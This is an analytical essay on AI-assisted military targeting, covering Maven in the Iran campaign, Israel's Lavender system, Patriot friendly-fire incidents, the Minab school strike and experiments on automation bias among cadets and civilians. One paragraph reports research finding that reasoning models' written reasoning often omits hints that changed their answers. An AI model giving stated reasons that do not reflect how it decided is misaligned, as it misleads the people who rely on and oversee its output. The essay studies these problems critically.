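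It is harder to say how much of the speed came from AI. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the 1,000 targets of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Cooper, who commanded the campaign, described that day's strikes as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). According to Airwars, Cooper was comparing firepower, so both statements may be true. Still, if US forces could deliver about half as much firepower without Maven, software cannot be the whole explanation. Aircraft, missiles and a target list that planners had built over years also made the pace possible.

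### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces the comparison of 20 staff with 2,000 to Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. The corps matched the performance of its benchmark, the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

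If the two teams handle the same number of targets, the smaller one has a hundredth of the staff time for each. An hour of combined work in 2003 becomes 36 seconds. Much of the lost time may have been drudgery, such as copying coordinates between systems, and losing that would do no harm.

Later retellings of the comparison tend to omit its limits. Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Nobody lives near these targets, so misjudging one kills no civilians. Probasco does not publish the details of the measurement, and she describes the teams as matching in efficiency. The comparison is good evidence that 20 people can move targets through the process as fast as 2,000 once did, but weak evidence that they can examine them as well.

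The corps's figures from a real war are lower, though the task was different. From 2022 it used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, and the Ukrainians then decided what to strike. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that the corps passed on 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest. Kraus also repeats one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The remark shows how quickly a person can agree, but it seems to concern what the software had detected. Agreeing that a shape is a tank is a smaller decision than agreeing to attack it.

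According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that units will become fast enough to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, while twenty people dividing the work without pausing would have 72 seconds. The Army presumably means to spread the decisions over many units, and whether they could be "high-quality" depends mostly on how many people share the work.

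### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for review time, about 20 seconds per target, comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending that long on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten.

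Working without a break, one person could get through all 37,000 names in less than nine days at 20 seconds each, but would need more than two years at half an hour each. Checking the target's sex would miss the most likely kind of mistake, in which the system classifies a civilian man as a fighter.

The Israeli army rejected this account and denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine every target and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

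Later reporting emphasised the commanders' role more. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, published by the New York Times in December 2024, described an order that let mid-ranking officers strike many more kinds of target and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The order was issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Before the war, commanders had rarely accepted risks on that scale. The newspaper also found that the army used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and then relied on AI to find more.

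These two explanations fit together quite well. Software can supply 37,000 names, but people decide how confident a rating must be, how many civilian deaths are acceptable and how long a reviewer has to look. Abraham's sources said the army made another such decision about two weeks into the war, when it allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. By their account, commanders removed the obligation to check, and changing the program's speed would not have restored it.

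The army and Abraham's sources agree that the army had a system called Lavender that compiled intelligence about people. The army has also acknowledged that its rules for opening fire changed after 7 October. They disagree about whether the system identified militants, how often it was wrong and how carefully analysts checked its output. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of their own practice. It may have been typical, and several of Abraham's other sources described similarly cursory checks, but nobody has published records from which to calculate an average.

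### A minute to stop a missile

All these strikes need somebody's approval, but in air defence people sometimes have only a veto. In automatic mode, a US Patriot missile battery fires at whatever its computer classes as a threat unless a soldier intervenes in time.

Sharkey cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 in arguing against fast vetoes. On 2 April a battery's computer displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the commander ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had decided to shoot, and destroyed an American F/A-18. To prevent this, the soldiers would have needed to recognise the false track, remember which mode the system was in and stop the launch, all within seconds.

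The British Tornado, shot down ten days earlier, is a less clear-cut example. The computer misidentified the returning aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the soldiers, who thought they were under attack, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. By Scharre's account they chose to fire, so they formally approved the engagement. But this differed little from firing without approval, because they had so little time, believed that waiting might kill them and had been trained to trust the system.

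Automatic fire was designed for large missile attacks, in which a crew could not consider each missile in turn, and Patriot batteries did engage all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missile attacks that came within their reach. But coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions over the same region. This made automatic fire dangerous, because many more of the objects on the screen were friendly than the setting was designed for.

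Other powers of refusal also take time to use. In allied operations, a national commander may hold a "red card", the right to keep that country's forces out of a strike that would break its rules. RUSI's commentary points out that to use the card, the commander needs time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. If a targeting cycle takes seconds, the commander may still formally hold the right but have no chance to use it.

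### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of AI-assisted targeting argue that it should give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. CSIS quotes him and concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more careful in discussing software that plans ammunition deliveries. They say staff could use the hours it saves either to respond faster or to review plans and explore more alternatives. Targeting staff would have the same choice between speed and review.

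If analysts spend three per cent of their time on analysis, as Cukor suggested, 2,000 people provide the equivalent of 60 analysing full time. A team of 20 that never has to fetch data provides the equivalent of 20, so the total time for thought falls by two-thirds. This is a rough sum, as Cukor was speaking loosely about analysts in general and not about that cell in 2003. But even on his figure, freeing people from data collection multiplies their thinking time by at most 33. If the staff shrinks a hundredfold, each target gets less thought than before when the number of targets stays the same, and much less when it rises tenfold.

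The evidence suggests armed forces have used much of the saved time to strike more targets. Probasco reports that the general who championed Maven at the XVIII Airborne Corps judged its progress by targeting efficiency. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He gave figures for users, data and targets but none for time spent on review. Airwars cites a report by +972 Magazine that Israel's air force used to run out of targets of military value when it struck 100 to 200 a day. Gospel removed that limit, and the air force continued bombing at a higher rate.

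None of this proves that people reviewed each target less carefully. A faster search can find more genuine targets. Faster analysis also doesn't always lead to more strikes. CSIS attributes the slower pace after the tenth day in Iran partly to aircraft that needed maintenance and crews that needed rest. When the number of available aircraft limits strikes, analysts could spend the time they save on reviewing targets.

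The spare hours could also go to other work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect commanders to move some of the freed staff to other jobs, and they warn that leaders impressed by the software may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements still need. CSIS adds that the original target list was probably running out by then, and that identifying and validating new targets takes time. The need for new targets puts pressure on this work, where reviewers most need the spare hours because new targets don't have years of preparation behind them. Unless commanders reserve those hours for review, or deliberately slow some decisions, finding new targets is likely to take them up.

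## What the approver is able to check

Extra time helps an officer only if there is something to examine. The officer who approves a strike usually works from a file containing coordinates, a label such as "rocket store", perhaps a confidence score, a few images and an estimate of civilian harm. In the Iran campaign, the Maven Smart System supplied several of these items. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the system suggested targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. According to Klare, it also proposed which unit should attack and with which munitions.

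An officer can fairly easily check whether the items in a file agree with each other, such as whether the coordinates fall on the building in the picture and whether the bomb suits its walls. Checking whether the file matches what is on the ground is much harder, because most of the evidence needed never appears on the screen.

### What the file leaves out

The age of the data is probably the most important omission. A file on the warehouse might combine a photograph from this morning with a label an analyst chose ten years ago. Unless the designers display both dates, the recent photograph makes the old label look current.

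Files also tend to omit the second most likely interpretation of the evidence. Suppose a program rates the warehouse 55% likely to be a rocket store and 40% likely to be a food store. If the screen shows only "rocket store", the officer never learns that the two ratings were close. The choice of images can also hide the alternative, for example when a file includes three frames of men loading crates but leaves out forty frames of bakery vans.

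Shared sources are harder to spot. Suppose the file lists an intelligence report, an entry in the target database and an assessment by an allied army as three confirmations. If each is wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only one time in a thousand. But the database entry may rest on the report, and the ally may have copied the database. In that case there is only one source, and the chance that all three are wrong is still one in ten. Merging everything into a single display saves analysts a lot of work, but it can hide where each item came from.

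An early mistake can produce its own supporting evidence. Suppose an image classifier wrongly labels a food warehouse as a rocket store. A second program gives a low estimate of civilian harm, because few civilians work in rocket stores. A third program ranks targets by military value and expected harm, so the building moves up the list. A language model then condenses the file into a confident paragraph. (Such models also sometimes invent information or citations, as Just Security points out.) The officer sees a label, a low harm estimate, a high rank and a fluent summary, all of which follow from one error. An officer who doubts the label has to discard the harm estimate too, although nothing on the screen links them.

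Errors accumulate even without this kind of reinforcement. If four programs run in sequence, each performs its step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, and no later step repairs a mistake, the final output is right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

### What a confidence score means in a new place

A confidence score appears to be the one item the officer can use to judge how far to trust the others. Statisticians call a score calibrated if it matches results, so that nine in ten targets scored at 90% are correctly labelled. Developers can test calibration only on cases where they know the right answer, and those cases come from particular places and times.

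Suppose a program looks for rocket stores among warehouses and gives every building it flags a score of 90%. It flags 90% of the rocket stores and 10% of the other warehouses. Its developers tested it in a region where half the warehouses held rockets, but the army then uses it in a region where only one in ten does.

| | Old region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses examined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
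| Rocket stores among them | 500 | 100 |
| Rocket stores flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Other warehouses flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 50% |

The program works exactly as well as before, and the screen still shows 90%, but half of the flagged buildings are now ordinary warehouses. The general rule is:

odds that a flag is correct = (share of real stores flagged ÷ share of other buildings flagged) × odds before the flag

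The first factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, in both regions. In the old region the odds were even before the flag, so they are 9 to 1 after it. In the new region the odds were 1 to 9 before the flag, so they are 1 to 1 after it.

The first factor can change as well. If local traders in the new region use the same lorries as the enemy's rocket force, the program might flag 20% of ordinary warehouses instead of 10%. Then only 90 of its 270 flags, or one in three, would be correct.

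Analysts could adjust the score if they knew how common rocket stores were in the new region and how often the program erred there. To learn this, they would have to find out what a sample of the buildings contained without relying on the program. That is difficult in enemy territory, especially in the first days of a war. Even after a strike, the rubble may not show what a building held.

The score may also cover less than the officer needs to know. A program can classify a shape as a lorry with 90% confidence without having assessed whether the building behind it is a lawful target. A score computed from an old file also doesn't show whether the file is still accurate.

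Just Security reports that in an early test, Maven's software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and the Pentagon has apparently published no comparable test of the current software, so outsiders cannot say how it would compare with human analysts today. The drop in snow is more instructive than the overall figure because it shows how badly an average can mislead an officer whose own targets are in snow.

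Even a current figure would need a clearer definition to be useful. "Correctly identified tanks 60% of the time" could mean that the software found six in ten of the tanks, or that six in ten of the objects it called tanks were tanks. An approver mainly needs the second number, because only the objects that the software called tanks come up for approval, including any tractors it mistook for tanks.

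### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab is the best-documented recent case of people approving an attack based on a faulty target file. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during the school day. Union representative Shiva Amelirad, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), says it was one of more than 30 schools of that name for children whose families had close ties to the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, or to other state institutions.

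The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. But Abdollah Karyanipak, a father, told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting at the door when the first explosion threw him backwards. His sons, aged seven and eight, both died. A local media organisation with government ties was present at the interview.

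Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182, and the most detailed come from Iranian authorities. Early Iranian state media reports gave at least 175 dead. A later state media count was 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A group of US senators cited at least 175 dead, but only about 120 of them children, according to the Office of Senator Gallego. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs of the aftermath and four from funerals, and examined satellite images of the cemetery where families apparently buried the victims. This is good evidence of mass deaths but doesn't establish the exact number. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the strike the deadliest reported of the war.

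The evidence points to the United States, although President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary American military investigation had also concluded that US forces were responsible.

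The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. According to the Post's analysis of satellite images, a wall had separated the two since 2015, the school had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, still coded the building as a military target in the data it passed to Central Command. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to people briefed by investigators and cited by The New York Times (2026).

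Reports differ on what the officers thought they were hitting. One of the Post's sources said the building was on the list as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters that Admiral Cooper described the case as complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. That would explain why the area interested American planners, but it does not make the school a lawful target, since a civilian building does not become a military objective by standing next to one.

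### The warnings about the Minab file

In 2019 an analyst flagged the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military continued to revalidate the school as a legitimate target (Kaine, 2026). Each revalidation may have looked like a fresh confirmation, but none corrected the original mistake.

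Commanders also had more general warnings. Cohen's sources say that critical databases carried alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says one of them said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened.

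These are two different failures. The 2019 note was not in the target file, so an officer could not have found it by studying the file. The alerts were in the databases, so according to Cohen, senior commanders knew that much of the data was old and accepted the risk. The name of the officer who gave the last approval for this building is not public, nor is whether that officer ever saw an alert. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. That view is stronger if the commanders saw the alerts, since looking at a recent satellite image was surely feasible.

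### Whether AI caused the mistake

Nobody has publicly established that an AI error caused the Minab strike. Maven suggested and ranked targets in the campaign, but that does not show that it selected this one. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site had probably already been on an American target list. According to an early legal analysis in Just Security, investigators were reportedly considering human error, an AI-assisted system or both, although officials called an AI cause unlikely. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan says she thinks outdated intelligence was the likely cause. She contrasts Minab with a 2024 US strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. He is the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials have acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting, though their acknowledgement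 does not prove that the software made the mistake.

Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would probably have avoided the error. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. His sources say human reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for such a comparison if something seems odd. But reviewers with an outdated file would have had little reason to find anything odd.

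He is probably right that software could have found the wall, but detection seems to have been the smaller part of the problem. According to the report of the 2019 note, a person had already seen the changes, and the finding stayed in a tool that did not feed the target database. A program's finding would have been just as useless in that tool.

Defense One (2026), like Oktenli, instead blames the speed of targeting. That fits the reports about expediency, but it does not explain why the label went uncorrected in the years between 2019 and the war, when there was no such hurry. The error led to deaths because the last chance to correct it came when targeting was rushed.

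The official findings might settle some of this, but the Pentagon has not released them. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April, according to lawmakers whom Cohen cites. In May Cooper said the inquiry was nearing its end. By early July the military had not ordered the detailed DIA review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced that review, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document had been all but finished for months and would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. On 20 October Hegseth said that the investigation was continuing and that the Pentagon would publish the results when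 the time came, according to *Хегсет* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

### Whether explanations help

Designers often propose that software should explain its recommendations so that an approver can catch its mistakes. An explanation might highlight part of an image, list the factors behind a ranking or give reasons in prose. These explanations show how an output follows from the data, so if the data are wrong, an explanation can be accurate and still support a strike on a school. In the Minab case, for example, the explanation "ranked high because it is part of a naval base" would have accurately reflected the file.

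Explanations might still expose errors in the software's reasoning, and researchers have tested this in other fields. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians short case descriptions with chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from a sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points if the model also highlighted the areas of the X-ray on which it based its advice. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with highlighting. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. The biased model's highlighting often fell on areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, but the clinicians mostly failed to use this clue.

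Explanations can also make people trust AI advice more in general. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

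In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants to find the exit of a maze with an AI system's advice. In hard mazes, which took real effort to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the system drew its proposed route, because they could see whether the line crossed a wall. In easy mazes the drawing made little difference. The explanation helped when it made checking the answer much easier than working it out.

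A language model's prose seldom allows that kind of check, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old, and the percentages may well not hold for current ones, but a commander would need evidence that a newer model's stated reasons were more faithful before relying on them.

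None of these experiments involved military targets, where the right answer is often unknown and the person checking may be under fire. The maze result still suggests that it might have helped at Minab if the file had shown the image the old label was based on next to a recent one, with both dates. An officer could then have seen the new wall, the separate entrances and the play area without relying on anyone's account of them.

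## Whether people overrule a machine's advice

An officer who spots an error in a target file still has to act on it. At Minab, someone who noticed the new wall and the play area would have had to trust that observation over the military label in the database, and then refuse the strike. Psychologists have studied such choices since at least the 1990s, and have found that people sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes reject correct advice.

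Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a food warehouse because the screen labels it "rocket store", although the pictures show many bakery vans. An officer makes an error of omission by overlooking rockets in the building next door because the software did not flag that building. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. An officer who dismisses a correct label because the system was wrong last week may be showing algorithm aversion.

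### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Few experiments on this subject have involved soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

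Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in training.

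To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They counted how often someone switched from their own answer to a wrong one from the AI.

| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
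| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The first row understates the bias because the AI's advice was right in roughly half of those rounds, so nobody had a chance to follow bad advice in them. The second row leaves these rounds out and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes towards it. The estimate for the cadets is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 12.1%, but that whole interval is below the civilians' interval, which starts at 15.0%.

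Even the second row understates how often people followed the machine's advice when it contradicted their own judgement. Some participants who received wrong advice had already made the same mistake, so they had nothing to change. Leaving them out would raise both percentages again.

Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as a measure of algorithm aversion, but it is harder to interpret and much less firm than their finding about automation bias. It seems to show that both groups rejected good advice almost half the time, but the count probably includes cadets who identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed, and kept their answer. If about half of the cadets' 516 rounds came with correct advice, 229 of roughly 258 such rounds count as aversion, or nearly nine in ten. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they can hardly have been wrong that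 often and then ignored the right answer. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more discerning, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets' attitudes fit this idea. They were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting, but also more likely to call it dangerous. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made hardly any difference to the civilians. The advice was right or wrong at random, so the description was no guide to its accuracy, but the cadets could not have known that.

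A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by adopting another person's answer. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

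The two groups also answered three years apart, and many people became familiar with chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from its wings requires no knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's willingness to take an AI system's advice may well have changed.

The cadets were all students who took part for a small bonus in a course, and they faced no consequences for wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers, whose age and experience could make them more or less prone to these mistakes. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because every participant examined the aircraft and answered before receiving any advice.

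### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how background in AI affects trust in it. They scored each person on familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge about it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest.

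Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know something trust it too readily, and people who know a lot understand its limits. If so, a short introductory course might make officers more deferential to AI.

But changing an answer is not in itself a mistake, since half of the advice was right. The curve shows how far advice moved people, and those who moved less may have had better judgement or more stubbornness. The top of the scale also represents few people, because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. In the West Point comparison, background in AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice, so scores on this index do not explain what set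 the cadets apart.

People in the survey also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Human advisers persuaded them more often than AI advisers when both had been extensively tested, but less often when both were still in training. Respondents may have assumed that even unfinished software would outperform a human novice.

Expertise in the job does not remove the problem either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

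### When people cannot check the advice

Deference can be far more common than in the aircraft experiments. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and they then decided whether to fire a missile.

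The robot introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The researchers did not tell them that the robot's opinions were random.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, the initial answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. Accuracy fell this far because the robot disagreed at random with participants who were usually right, so it was usually wrong when it disagreed.

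The robot's agreement was also no evidence that people were right, but it raised their confidence in their answers by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A matching label on the screen could likewise make an officer who already thinks the warehouse holds rockets more confident, even if the label comes from a faulty source.

The machine's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed with them and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. Text on a targeting screen may therefore be almost as persuasive as a humanoid robot.

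Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, and the participants did trust a robot that deserved no trust. But they were not simply careless, since they had been more confident in the answers they kept than in those they reversed, and were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Their reliance on the robot was also partly excusable, because they could no longer see the marked image and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. A second opinion from a reliable source is useful to someone relying on a vague memory.

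This probably explains much of the difference from the West Point experiment, where civilians switched in about 18% of the rounds with wrong advice. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, so the two figures have different denominators, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wings and tail with a guide, whereas the drone operators had nothing to compare.

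Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. But their participants, like someone approving a strike from a file with little information, have to accept or reject a label without seeing the evidence for it.

### Advice that arrives before an opinion

In both the aircraft and drone experiments, people committed to an answer before they received any advice. An officer who opens a target file usually sees the machine's label at once and may never form an independent opinion to defend. The experiments could therefore underestimate how much officers defer to the machine in real targeting.

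An older experiment for the US Navy, reported in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, comes closer to this situation. Cummings and Guerlain were helping to design the controls for a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile to send. They gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student made one decision with the table alone and another with symbols that ranked the three missiles able to reach the new target. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the ranking did not take into account and that made the recommended missile the wrong choice.

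The recommendations made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. When the recommendation was wrong, more students chose the wrong missile. They also decided just as quickly as when it was right, which suggests that the conflict between the ranking and the briefing did not make many of them stop and check.

Cummings and Guerlain then removed the ranking from their prototype. The software would still find every missile that could reach the target, but the operator would compare them without a recommendation. This kept most of the saving in labour, because the search is laborious when there might be 128 missiles in the air. The experiment did not compare approval with a timed veto, so it does not show which leads to more deference.

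*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a more extreme example. In a 1999 experiment, participants monitored gauges while doing a second task, and 39 out of 40 followed incorrect automated instructions, even though other indications contradicted the instructions and participants could have checked them. In a later study by the same psychologists, people in simulated flights made fewer errors of both commission and omission when they had to justify their strategies and results.

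Cummings expects this sense of responsibility to weaken when several people share a task, and suspects that people can shift part of the blame to a computer as they would to another colleague. This is a reason to doubt that five people who sign a target file have each really checked it.

### Deference to human advisers

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for the AI. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) found the same for a moral judgement.

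For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose one of five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After they had chosen, the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which was to sacrifice the civilians. Twenty of the cadets with a robot (48.8%) and 10 of those with a human assistant (47.6%) changed their answer.

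The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if that meant losing more soldiers. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their minds, 28 changed them again, including 16 who returned to their original position.

There is no agreed right answer to this dilemma, so a change of mind is not an error. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so they cannot rule out that some cadets would have changed their answers anyway. With only 21 people in the human group, the near-identical percentages are weak evidence that robots and people are equally persuasive. But the size of the shifts suggests that many cadets had no firm view on how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians', and that whoever advised them last influenced them considerably.

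If people defer to human analysts as readily as to software, replacing the software with analysts would not make an approving officer more independent. The officer would still need a reason to doubt the advice and a way to check it.

### The airliner and the USS *Vincennes*

In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as accepting it. They write, citing the CSET report, that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own mistaken judgement.

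Cummings explains the disaster differently. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards the ship, but it was climbing. Investigators found no fault in the software or hardware, but the display did not show how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Sailors had to calculate this during combat, in their heads or on paper, by comparing readings from different times.

Kahn and colleagues agree with Cummings that the system held sound data and that the crew acted on a false belief, but the two accounts differ on whether the crew distrusted the machine. A sailor who disbelieves the words "civilian airliner" on a screen is rejecting the machine's output, while one who misreads a series of altitudes may trust it completely. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the crew needed more confidence in Aegis. If Cummings is right, they needed a better display.

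The *Vincennes* case is therefore a doubtful example of algorithm aversion, but it is a good reason not to assume that human judgement is safer. The Patriot crews of 2003 erred by relying on a faulty identification, while the *Vincennes* crew erred even though the correct altitudes were available on board.

### What a rejection rate shows

Suppose an army announces that its officers reject 40% of the targets its software nominates. Whether that rate is evidence of careful review depends on which targets they reject.

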